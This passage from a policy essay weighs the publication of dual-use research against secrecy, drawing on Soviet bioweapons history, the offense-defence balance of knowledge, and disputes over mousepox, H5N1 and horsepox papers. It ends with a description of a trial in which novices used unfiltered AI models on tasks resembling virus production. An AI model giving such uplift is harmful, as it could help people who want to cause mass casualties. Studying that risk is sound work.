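The evidence for that is thin. According to the slides, no available Politburo document or surviving account of the 1971 decision mentions the false information, and none of the former Soviet scientists whom the two historians interviewed had heard of it. But most of the records are still closed, and the interviewees were not senior enough to have seen raw intelligence. The operation may have made little difference, but it still spoils the case as a test, because Moscow was receiving two American accounts at once and the secret one would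 have looked more credible to an intelligence service.

### Sverdlovsk and the admission of 1992

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. In the late 1980s a Soviet general was still falsely telling audiences in Geneva and the United States that bad meat had caused the deaths. The plant closed, and the Soviet Union moved production to Kazakhstan.

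A fatal accident and the years of protests that followed did not end the programme, but the prospect of inspectors does seem to have worried the leadership. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty were likely to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, though the military kept winning extensions and advanced research continued. The prospect of inspections evidently influenced Moscow more than the example of an open laboratory in Maryland.

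The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. London and Washington protested privately in May 1990. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took the draft Soviet reply to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew "none of what is written here is true." Alibek defected in 1992 and told his story in *Biohazard* (1999), written with Stephen Handelman. Internal documents show that the top Soviet leaders debated the cover-up as the protests continued, according to the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

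President Boris Yeltsin admitted in January 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, and he banned the programme in April. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign visitors, and its officials later went back to denying that there had been an offensive programme.

### Would secrecy have done better?

American openness did not stop the Soviet Union. It is much harder to say whether secrecy would have.

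The Soviet programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, while the United States still had a secret offensive programme. One of the Soviet scientists later claimed that the military had thought of closing theirs. Within about two years of Nixon's announcement, the Soviet leadership had decided on a huge expansion. Taken alone, this sequence favours secrecy, but genetic engineering became possible and Ovchinnikov gained influence in the same years, and either could have produced the expansion by itself.

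The secret American programme had also provoked Moscow. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff's account of a Soviet decree of August 1967 that described the American chemical and biological effort as extensive and successful and called for Soviet preparations to match it. If the United States had kept its weapons, the Soviet military could truthfully have made the same argument for expansion in 1971.

The timing also weakens the test. At the end of 1971 USAMRIID had been publishing under the new policy for only two years, so its record can hardly have influenced the original Soviet decision. A fairer test is whether the next eighteen years of open work persuaded the Soviet government to stop. They did not, partly because the programme employed tens of thousands of people by then and few officials knew enough about it to object.

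The Soviet case shows that a determined government will not necessarily give up its programme because its rival works in the open. Openness might still sway a government that is undecided or mainly afraid. One failure does not show that openness never works, since a government that was dissuaded would have left historians very little to find.

### The return of secrecy

Some American biodefence work later became secret. On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon team had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a genetically altered Russian strain of anthrax to test whether the American vaccine would stop it. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Critics replied that American officials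 would have been alarmed to find another country doing such work in secret. A few weeks later someone posted the anthrax letters, and spending on biodefence rose steeply, including on classified studies of possible threats.

Okutani opposes the change. She argues that secret threat assessment tends to be self-reinforcing, because analysts work out what they could build and then assume that the enemy has built it. In her best example, from the Second World War, American officials feared that Germany was about to use botulinum toxin, partly because American scientists had shown that it could be made. In 1943 the Army tested prisoners of war and found no sign that they had been immunised, as troops preparing to use the toxin probably would have been. The finding had little effect, and the programme moved into military production anyway. According to Zilinskas, Germany had no offensive programme.

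The case for secrecy rests on the Soviet experience. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was meagre for most of the time it ran, and Soviet scientists were trying to make germs that could evade existing vaccines and tests. That strengthens the argument, which Meselson had rejected in 1970, for studying possible new weapons in secret. Publishing the findings would also give an attacker a list of weaknesses. In testimony to Congress that Aftergood (2007) reports in *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research*, the security specialist Gerald Epstein said that biology should keep a strong presumption of openness, since restricting knowledge about disease can lead to deaths. But he thought some exceptions were necessary because some adversaries were known to be interested in biological weapons. He also said that classified work was a much smaller part of the programme than many people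 suspected.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Okutani accepts that the Army could classify individual results. She objects to making the work itself secret, which keeps foreign scientists out of the laboratory and invites the suspicion Meselson had warned of.

Even unclassified work became harder to share after 2001, because the United States required foreign laboratories to meet its physical security standards before American scientists could work with them on the most dangerous germs. Some laboratories could not afford to do so, and joint projects of the kind USAMRIID had relied on ended.

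## When publication removes a secret advantage

A government that builds biological weapons has a military reason to hide them as well as a legal one, because they do far more damage to people who are not expecting them. If disclosure removes the surprise, the weapons lose value even if nobody punishes the government. The same is true of any plan that works only while the other side is unaware of it, such as reading its coded messages or following its submarines.

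### Biological weapons and surprise

*Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) describes biological weapons' reliance on surprise as an Achilles' heel. An attack can go unnoticed for days because the first symptoms often look like those of an ordinary illness. But a defender who knows what the enemy has can vaccinate people beforehand, stock the right drugs and tell doctors what to look for. Nuclear weapons lack this weakness because knowing about a warhead does little to protect the city it is aimed at.

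Koblentz, like Okutani, concludes that biological weapons make poor deterrents, because a threat detailed enough to be believed also helps the enemy prepare. In two of his examples, secrecy undermined the threat. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, which their commanders could launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. This could not have deterred Israel or the United States, which learned of it only in 1995. In the late 1960s, North Korea reportedly acted aggressively, believing its new chemical and biological weapons would make the Americans cautious, but the Americans didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully.

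Another political scientist, Susan Martin, had predicted that biological weapons would let small states hold off great powers, much as nuclear weapons do. Koblentz accepts that they might deter an enemy from using the same kind of weapon. He doubts they could do much more, because their effects are hard to predict and a retaliating government may not be able to wait for good conditions. An aggressor can choose its moment and protect its own troops first. Koblentz borrows a comparison from Jervis, who quoted a nineteenth-century newspaper's argument that sword canes and other concealed blades were useless for defence, so anyone who carried one had prepared for murder.

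If Koblentz is right, exposure hurts aggressors more than it hurts governments that only want to be left alone, which strengthens the case for publication. But the defenders he describes learn about a particular enemy's weapons, often from defectors such as Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes and fled to Jordan in 1995, a few years after Pasechnik and Alibek went to the West. Scientific articles seldom contain that kind of information. Defenders can learn from an article that something is possible, but they still have to guess whether an enemy is doing it.

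Defenders also have to act on what they learn, which can take a long time. Koblentz reported that developing a new vaccine for biodefence typically took eight to ten years, whereas turning a germ into a weapon took two or three. Even an existing vaccine may not reach many people. In December 2002, with war against Iraq approaching, the United States began vaccinating soldiers and health workers against smallpox. The armed forces vaccinated more than 500,000 people. The civilian programme aimed for 440,000 but had reached fewer than 40,000 by late 2003.

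If publication exposes an attacker's secret weapon, the attacker may find another that defenders don't expect. Iraq and the Soviet Union both chose some germs that American experts had not expected. Exposing one country's weapon also doesn't help against an attacker nobody is watching. Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents a dozen times in the early 1990s, and the authorities found out only years later, when the sect's leaders went on trial. Nobody had prepared for those attacks, which failed because the sect had mistakenly used harmless versions of the agents.

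### Which secrets a government can afford to reveal

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, discuss the exceptions, which they call clandestine capabilities. These exploit a weakness that the enemy could repair if it knew about it.

Political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long think the decision to reveal such a secret should depend mainly on whether its owner has other ways to do the same job and how easily the enemy could fix the weakness.

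| | Enemy can fix the weakness easily | Enemy would struggle to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no other way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| Owner has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

The main historical case in *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) is the American hunt for Soviet submarines, which Long also describes in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the US Navy could find the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. It kept this secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to respond quickly if they found out. Then a spy ring led by John Walker gave the secret away. The Soviet Union built missiles with a much longer range and kept its submarines close to home, where it could protect them.

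The Americans took years to recover some of the advantage they had lost. In the 1980s they began to discuss it openly, including in testimony to Congress, because they were now confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines, whatever they learned. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" and convince them it was too high to climb.

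Walker's disclosure destroyed an American advantage, while the one in the 1980s advertised an advantage the Soviets could not easily take away. Scientists who publish to prevent a secret advantage hope for something like the first effect. The second is ordinary deterrence by a stronger power, which works only if that power stays stronger after everybody knows about its advantage.

Green and Long advise the owners of secrets, but their table can also help someone who wants to take an advantage away. The secrets that owners should guard most closely are the ones whose publication helps victims most, because the victims can fix the weakness and the owner has no alternative. Long's example of an easy fix is a software flaw that takes a few lines of code to repair. Where a fix would take years, publication helps the victim much less and may give the method to others. *Correspondence* (Allison,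 Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, discusses the risk that the technology spreads.

Governments can also reveal part of a secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could show it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding the technical data. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked and fed it false details about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, discusses disclosures that provoke a rival into spending on defences against something it only partly understands.

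These tactics make openness less reassuring. A rival that knows governments disclose information to mislead others has reason to distrust an honest disclosure too, as Soviet officials distrusted the American one.

### Bohr and the open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr hoped to end the competition for secret advantages. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he learned that the Americans and British were building an atomic bomb. In a July 1944 memo to President Roosevelt, he wrote that without an agreement to control such weapons, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage (quoted in Bohr 1950, *Open Letter to the United Nations*).

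Several countries had explored atomic weapons in secret because they feared being left behind, and Bohr expected that fear to drive a far more dangerous race after the war. He thought that to prevent it, governments would have to exchange information and open up their industries and military preparations, which they would hardly consider unless each received a guarantee of common security in return. In March 1945 he added that access to scientific discoveries would not be enough, and that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control.

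By 1948 negotiations at the United Nations had stalled, and Niels Bohr urged the American government to offer full mutual openness anyway. He argued that the offer would do some good even if others refused it, because they would in effect be admitting that their cause could not survive scrutiny. He made the case publicly in an open letter dated 9 June 1950.

Bohr thought inspectors could enforce an agreement on atomic weapons, partly because making the explosive material took a very distinctive kind of effort. Biological weapons work is much harder for inspectors to identify because it can look like defensive or civilian work. Bohr warned in his letter that medical science had also created the means to kill on a terrifying scale, but he had no comparable plan for controlling them.

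A more basic objection is that rivals sometimes understand each other and still want incompatible things. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reports Kristin Lord's argument that information about military capabilities may reveal weakness and encourage the strong to attack the weak. A small country with few defences might be safer if its neighbours are unsure what it has. Bohr's guarantee of common security was meant to address this danger. Without such a guarantee, a weak country would take a serious risk by opening up first.

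The best evidence for Bohr's view came much later. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), which marked the letter's 75th anniversary, the physicist Frank von Hippel credits the Soviet scientist Evgeny Velikhov with several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny. Von Hippel argues that they helped end the nuclear arms race, though they may also have resulted from Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to end it. This openness did not extend to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the government was still hiding in those years.

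### Kantrowitz and openness without a bargain

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the American engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued that an open democracy would come out ahead in a long peacetime rivalry, even if its rival stayed secretive. The title comes from Bohr's remark that openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz accepted that openness gives information to enemies, but he thought the democracy would gain more from it than they would.

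Kantrowitz reasoned that large advances in technology require trying unexpected ideas and finding mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to correct, but others are "cherished" by powerful people whose money or reputation depends on them. In open science, an outsider can challenge a cherished error by publishing in a journal. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight, which the powerful people usually win. Over time, secrecy also helps officials hide waste and advance their own careers. Kantrowitz thought secrecy could still work for a few years in an emergency, as it did in the Second World War, before these abuses spread, and he did not object to hiding submarine positions.

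Kantrowitz's best example was cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, objected to academic research on cryptography. He said it would reveal to other countries that their codes were insecure, and might produce codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz replied that if a few mathematicians working in the open could find what foreign governments' secret experts had missed, they might also find what the NSA had missed.

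Inman's objection is also an example of how publication can remove a secret advantage. The NSA would lose its advantage over a country with weak codes once that country learned its codes were weak and changed them. The NSA was trying to protect that advantage, while Kantrowitz argued that the United States also had weaknesses to discover.

Kantrowitz offered few other examples. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, objects that private companies usually develop products in secret and often succeed. One commenter adds that the NSA probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before academics did, and that nuclear scientists who held back their results before the Manhattan Project may have given it a decisive lead. The commenter mainly doubts that secrecy does more damage over time, because agencies that have done secret work for decades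 do not seem to have become dramatically worse at it. If the harm from secrecy stays constant, a government could reasonably accept it indefinitely.

Koblentz's history of biological weapons programmes gives Kantrowitz some support. In South Africa, a committee approved large sums for a secret programme it did not understand, and the programme's managers enriched themselves. In 1990 Gorbachev ordered the Soviet programme to stop research and testing, but the general in charge inserted a loophole into the decree and withheld it from his institutes. These cases show that secrecy can hide fraud and disobedience, but not that the programmes would have produced better weapons in the open. The fraud in South Africa may even have made the country's neighbours safer.

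The part of Kantrowitz's argument that matters for deterrence is that open research may produce better defences. Potential attackers would then face a stronger opponent, whether or not they had lost a secret advantage.

### Alertness drugs and brain stimulation

Military research on sleep, drugs and brain stimulation is probably the best example of publication removing one side's advantage with little danger. Tired soldiers make mistakes, and armies have long looked for remedies for fatigue. Bavarian soldiers received cocaine on manoeuvres in 1883, according to *DARPA on Your Mind* (Moreno, 2004). When Moreno wrote, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was looking for ways to keep soldiers alert for up to seven days without harm.

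Much of this research is public. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (Tennison and Moreno, 2012) describes a report for the US Army which found that amphetamines and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, were about equally good at reducing mental decline from fatigue. In a DARPA-sponsored study, a brain chemical given through the nose restored the short-term memory of sleep-deprived monkeys. DARPA also supported work on stimulating the brain with weak electric currents and, with the Army, funded research towards ultrasound devices that could fit inside a helmet.

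A rival army that reads the modafinil report can use the same drug, so that neither side's pilots are more alert than the other's, while a terrorist gains almost nothing from it. This is hard to call deterrence, because few governments would start a war because of an alertness drug, and Tennison and Moreno offer no evidence that any rival changed its plans after reading such research.

Soldiers may not benefit when every army uses the same drug, since no army gains an edge and all the troops bear the side effects. American soldiers must accept medical treatment that makes them fit for duty, and Tennison and Moreno worry that commanders could push them into using unproven enhancements.

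Tennison and Moreno were mainly concerned with accountability. Some scientists might want nothing to do with military neuroscience, but cutting public science off from national security "may only drive the same research underground," where outsiders would lose the chance to object. Moreno's earlier article describes what happened in secret during the 1950s, when the CIA gave LSD to people without telling them and a psychiatric patient died of a mescaline overdose in an experiment under a secret Army contract. By contrast, DARPA disclosed its plan for LifeLog, a database of everything a person wrote, said and saw, and cancelled it after a public outcry. Openness stopped that project by letting the government's own citizens object.

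If the research were done in secret, any advantage it produced would become secret again, and a rival would have to guess how much the other side had achieved. That is a reason to keep publishing, at least for work that helps soldiers stay awake. It does not apply to drugs that incapacitate people, which the Chemical Weapons Convention treats as toxic chemicals. A published recipe for one would help an attacker whether or not the victims had also read it.

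### Expected harm before and after publication

A simple formula helps in comparing these cases. The harm to expect in a year is

H = n × a × s × V

where n is the number of actors able to attack, a is the chance that each of them attacks in a given year, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, and V is the damage from a successful attack. (V has a different meaning here from the one in Schaub's comparison, where it stood for the value of leaving things as they are.)

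Deterrence lowers a and defence lowers s. Either can happen alone, since a convincing bluff lowers only a and an effective defence that nobody hears about lowers only s. If V stays the same, publication reduces harm when a × s shrinks by a larger factor than n grows. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | n | a | s | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state holds the secret | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01V |
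| Publication, followed by a defence | 4 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.004V |
| Publication of something small groups can use and nobody can block | 50 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.2V |

In the second row, four times as many actors can attack, but a × s falls to a tenth of what it was, so the expected harm drops by 60 per cent. In the third row, the expected harm is twenty times as high as under secrecy because fifty actors can attack, though each is half as likely to do so as the original state and a little less likely to succeed. Small groups might also do less damage than a state, but they would have to do only a twentieth as much for the total to return to 0.01V.

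The second row depends on the advantage disappearing once others share it. Sharing an alertness drug cancels the advantage, and a country warned that its codes are weak can change them. A lethal germ is still lethal when the victim's government also has a sample, so for weapons like that, a fall in a or s has to come mainly from a defence.

The timing of the defence also matters. Suppose three more actors acquire the weapon six years before the defence is ready, a plausible gap given Koblentz's estimates for vaccines and weapons. If in those years all four are as likely to attack and to succeed as the first state was, the expected harm is 0.04V a year, or 0.03V more than under secrecy. Over six years the extra harm is 0.18V. Once the defence is ready, publication reduces expected harm by 0.006V a year, so it takes thirty years to offset the extra harm.

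Most of the improvement in the second row comes from the defence. If the state's rivals could develop the same defence without publishing anything, n would stay at 1, s would fall to 0.1 and the expected harm would be 0.002V, half the harm with publication. If they also announced that they had a defence, without explaining the weapon, a might fall to 0.01 and the harm to 0.001V. So publishing is the better choice only if the defence requires it, perhaps because the people who could build it are scattered across universities and companies, as Kantrowitz would expect, or because nobody knows which potential victims need to be warned.

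Publication looks better if the secret has already leaked. Once a spy ring or a defector has given several governments the means to attack, publishing adds fewer new attackers and still informs the defenders. But a government may not know about the leak, just as the US Navy didn't know Walker was selling its secrets.

The most difficult number to estimate is n, because many of the people who read a paper could not put it to use.

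## What published research gives to attackers and to defenders

Publishing a finding helps only those attackers who did not already have it and could use it, and it helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, broke these two conditions into a list of factors. They wrote for AI researchers, who had begun arguing in 2019 about whether to publish work that others could misuse. Many of those researchers borrowed their arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually publish it once the maker has had time to write a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the same reasoning holds in other fields. They considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not benefits such as faster science, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

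### What a paper adds for an attacker

A paper gives little to an attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it independently or by getting it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe call this possibility "counterfactual possession." How likely it is depends on who has the expertise. If only a few well-meaning laboratories could make the discovery, attackers gain much more from its publication.

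Scientists often add that another laboratory is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think scientists should ignore this, because every laboratory can say it, and if they all do, the result comes out however dangerous it is. They suggest scientists ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice for a journal or a funder, whose rules cover many people. It is less convincing for a lone scientist whose rivals really will publish, since holding back would delay the result by only a few months.

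The attacker must also be able to understand and apply the research. Some attackers never read the journals, or would not understand them. Some papers contain nearly everything a misuser needs, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and skill. Defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detector helps anyone who wants to evade it. The Soviet programme's attempts to defeat vaccines show why this matters for biodefence papers.

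Together these factors mean that research helps attackers most when they can use a finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose a paper describes an experiment on a dangerous virus. A state institute with hundreds of virologists could have done the experiment without the paper, and a man with a grudge and no training can't follow the paper. But two biology graduates with access to a laboratory might be able to repeat the experiment, even though they could never have thought of it.

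Who benefits from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even strong states benefit from reading about it. If a finished attack program needs no skill to run, publishing it helps even beginners. One AI paper can help several groups, because the insight helps skilled teams, the code helps less skilled ones, and the model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

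### What defenders can do with it

Defenders may also have had the knowledge already. A report of one weakness is valuable to them when a system has many hidden ones, but they learn nothing new from a warning about a technology that has a single, obvious misuse.

The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution and whether one exists. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, or the attack may be powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. A solution then has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can fix it for everybody at once, but nobody can change every lock in a country. The benefit varies widely across Shevlane and Dafoe's examples.

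| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | Can it spread quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | Yes, through automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | No, because owners must change the locks by hand |
| How to attack a facility with drones | No cheap and effective one in 2020 | No, because each site has many points to protect |
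| How to make a virus that resists vaccination | Sometimes none | Only if someone finds one |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none against the resulting bomb | Little to spread |

In the 2003 master-key case, locksmiths accused a computer security researcher of irresponsibility for publishing his work. Each side was following habits that made sense in its own field.

Shevlane and Dafoe use uranium enrichment to show how knowledge can favour attackers even when both sides receive it. If scientists had published enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but a centrifuge design would not have helped either country build a better bunker. They concede in a footnote that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks, because an attacker becomes vulnerable to retaliation. That concession is important, but it concerns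 deterrence by punishment between governments that can find each other.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expect publication to increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and people can't update those habits as they update software. Programs that detect AI-made material help, but attackers can train against them. Large technology companies, which do much of the defending, are also likely to discover the relevant insights on their own, so they gain less from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned about typical cases and did not count actual ones.

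### Two earlier models

Shevlane and Dafoe built on Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), which they summarise as contrasting open-source software with military defences. Flaws in widely used software are hard to hide, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them, so disclosure tends to help defenders. An army that published a map of its land mines would help its enemies and learn little from outsiders.

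In *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel considered what governments should publish when terrorists might read it, for example when a government has found weaknesses in its commercial nuclear power plants. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Shapiro and Siegel's answer depends on how likely attackers are to know of the weaknesses already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix others.

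A simplified calculation shows how the two conditions trade off. Let k be the chance that attackers already know about a weakness, and f the chance that publishing it leads to a repair. Suppose that nobody repairs it if it stays secret and that every attacker learns of it if it doesn't. Under secrecy, attackers have a usable weakness with probability k. After publication they have one with probability 1 − f. Publishing is safer when

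f > 1 − k

If attackers have a 30 per cent chance of knowing already, publication is justified only if it leads to a repair more than 70 per cent of the time. If they almost certainly know, even a small chance of a repair justifies it. The calculation leaves out privately telling the plant's owner, which would often be better than publishing or staying silent. It also assumes that attackers can use whatever they read, which is much more likely to be true of a software flaw than of a virus.

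### Four disputes in biology

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had altered the mousepox virus, and that the new version killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox. If the same change worked in smallpox, an attacker might be able to make a version the vaccine didn't stop.

Lewis and colleagues describe the argument that followed. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. That is a reason to warn careful scientists and doesn't depend on deterring malicious ones. Critics replied that information about manipulating a virus as lethal as smallpox could only endanger the public. Another team at the same institution thought the result had been predictable and nobody should have attempted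 the work.

If that team was right, the paper gave skilled attackers little new information, and skilled defenders didn't need the warning either. But the warning seems to have mattered. Some experts credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Such drugs could in principle discourage an attack, though Lewis and colleagues mention no attacker who took any notice. They think a result like this one has to meet a higher standard before publication, because it would give an attacker a large part of what they need and, in the worst case, could threaten civilisation.

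The next dispute concerned a paper, accepted by *Science* in 2005, on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The US government's new advisory board on dual-use research voted unanimously for publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper whatever the board decided.

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, see Kennedy's remark as a warning. Scientists and editors usually lack security training and access to secret intelligence, and both benefit from publishing. They conclude that governments may sometimes restrict dangerous results, for example by sharing them only with people working on protection. But because repressive governments routinely call speech dangerous to suppress it, they want stronger safeguards than an official's estimate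 of costs and benefits.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the paper on rebuilding the 1918 flu virus had little value as a warning, because the virus was already known to have been deadly. Defenders could gain only a better understanding of why it was deadly, which might eventually improve vaccines or treatments. Such gains are slow and hard to trace to one paper, whereas a capable but not brilliant laboratory could benefit immediately from knowing how others had rebuilt the virus.

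The longest dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different route. H5N1 rarely infects people, but Lewis and colleagues report that 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections since 2003 had died. The advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details of the methods. It reversed itself in 2012, after both teams had revised their papers and said more about the public health benefits.

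Opponents feared that the genetic sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a pandemic strain. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if such a strain were as lethal as ordinary H5N1, although they note that the laboratory strains were less deadly, at least in ferrets. Supporters answered that the mutations already existed in nature, though not all in one strain, and that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which ones to look for. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. They suggest treating nature as one of the attackers, so that publication helps people who would misuse the research while secrecy helps the natural virus. But a virus can't be deterred, so better monitoring helps defence but is little evidence of whether publication deters people.

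In January 2018 a journal published an account of how scientists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, hoping to use it in a vaccine. Critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox and asked why anybody had published it. Lewis and colleagues count the case among those suggesting that existing safeguards sometimes fail. The alarm was hardly needed, because the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus had already shown that scientists could bring back a vanished virus.

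All four disputes were about possible misuse, and Lewis and colleagues name nobody who used the findings to cause harm. Nobody can know what attackers would have done if the journals had refused to publish. In these disputes, the strongest reason for publishing was usually to help defenders or warn colleagues, not to deter attackers.

### When secrecy holds back the defenders

Secrecy can also make an attack look more promising than it is. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also kept the sequence from most of the scientists who might have developed an antitoxin. When other laboratories later received samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first reports suggested and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

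In the meantime, anyone following the journals would have believed that the poison had no antidote. Although withholding the sequence made the poison harder to obtain, the belief that it was untreatable made it more attractive to attackers. An early correction would have strengthened deterrence by denial without requiring a new defence.

The microbiologist Paul Keim, whom Lewis and colleagues quote, complained that regulation does not help "if it slows the progress of countermeasure development." David Franz, a retired colonel who commanded the military laboratory USAMRIID, similarly objects to adding another set of rules. He argues that concern over dual-use research has focused on influenza and the traditional biological weapons, which are a small part of the threat, and that laboratories can become safer and more productive without more regulation.

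The security rules that hampered USAMRIID's joint projects after 2001 are some evidence that such delays happen. But neither Keim nor Franz measures how long restrictions delay research, and people who run laboratories benefit from having fewer rules. The botulinum case is better evidence because other scientists could check the original claim, but it is only one case.

Trying to keep a result secret after people know it exists may be the worst choice, because a public fight over whether to publish it shows attackers which ideas frighten experts. Lewis and colleagues add that such a fight can reward scientists who want attention. In the H5N1 dispute, the request to remove details came after Fouchier had described the work at a conference.

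Lewis and colleagues therefore reject a general preference for openness or secrecy, and ask which attackers and defenders a given piece of information would help. They think at least limited disclosure of the botulinum sequence was probably the better choice, because an attacker would still have needed considerable skill to make a weapon from it, and the toxin was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. For harder cases, they advise treating uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. This is sensible for a possible pandemic, but the botulinum researchers were also cautious, and their caution delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than they thought.

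### Attackers who read, and what texts leave out

The best evidence that attackers use open sources is still the Soviet Union's use of Rosebury's writings and the declassified bomblet design. The Soviet Union had the staff and factories to use what it read, so it did not face the barrier that would stop a small group.

There is much less evidence about terrorists. Al-Qaeda got the idea for its programme from American alarm about bioterrorism, which doesn't show that it learned any methods from scientific papers. Aum Shinrikyo's mistaken use of harmless agents came from a lack of knowledge as well as a lack of competence, and a better-informed adviser might have noticed the mistake.

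The usual explanation for such failures is a lack of tacit knowledge. Lewis and colleagues cite the standard work on the subject, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for the view that scientists seldom write this know-how down, which may make it an important barrier to misuse. If so, publication raises n, the number of actors able to attack, by much less than the number of readers. The barrier also hinders defenders, who have to learn the same skills before they can build on a paper.

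Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) divides this knowledge into three kinds. Some is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, some is physical, like a surgeon's touch, and some exists only in a team whose members have learned to work together. It also estimates how long each skill takes to learn.

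| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the skills at the top of the table. Their figures support the claim that basic skills are common. Their argument depends more on the claim about the simplest route, which rests on their own judgement, drawn from about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. Aum's record is some evidence against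 that claim, though one sect's failures don't show how a better-trained group would do.

### How much AI help changes

A chatbot could weaken the barrier in a way that a paper can't, because it answers questions and suggests what to do when something goes wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction, and the models ran without the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests.

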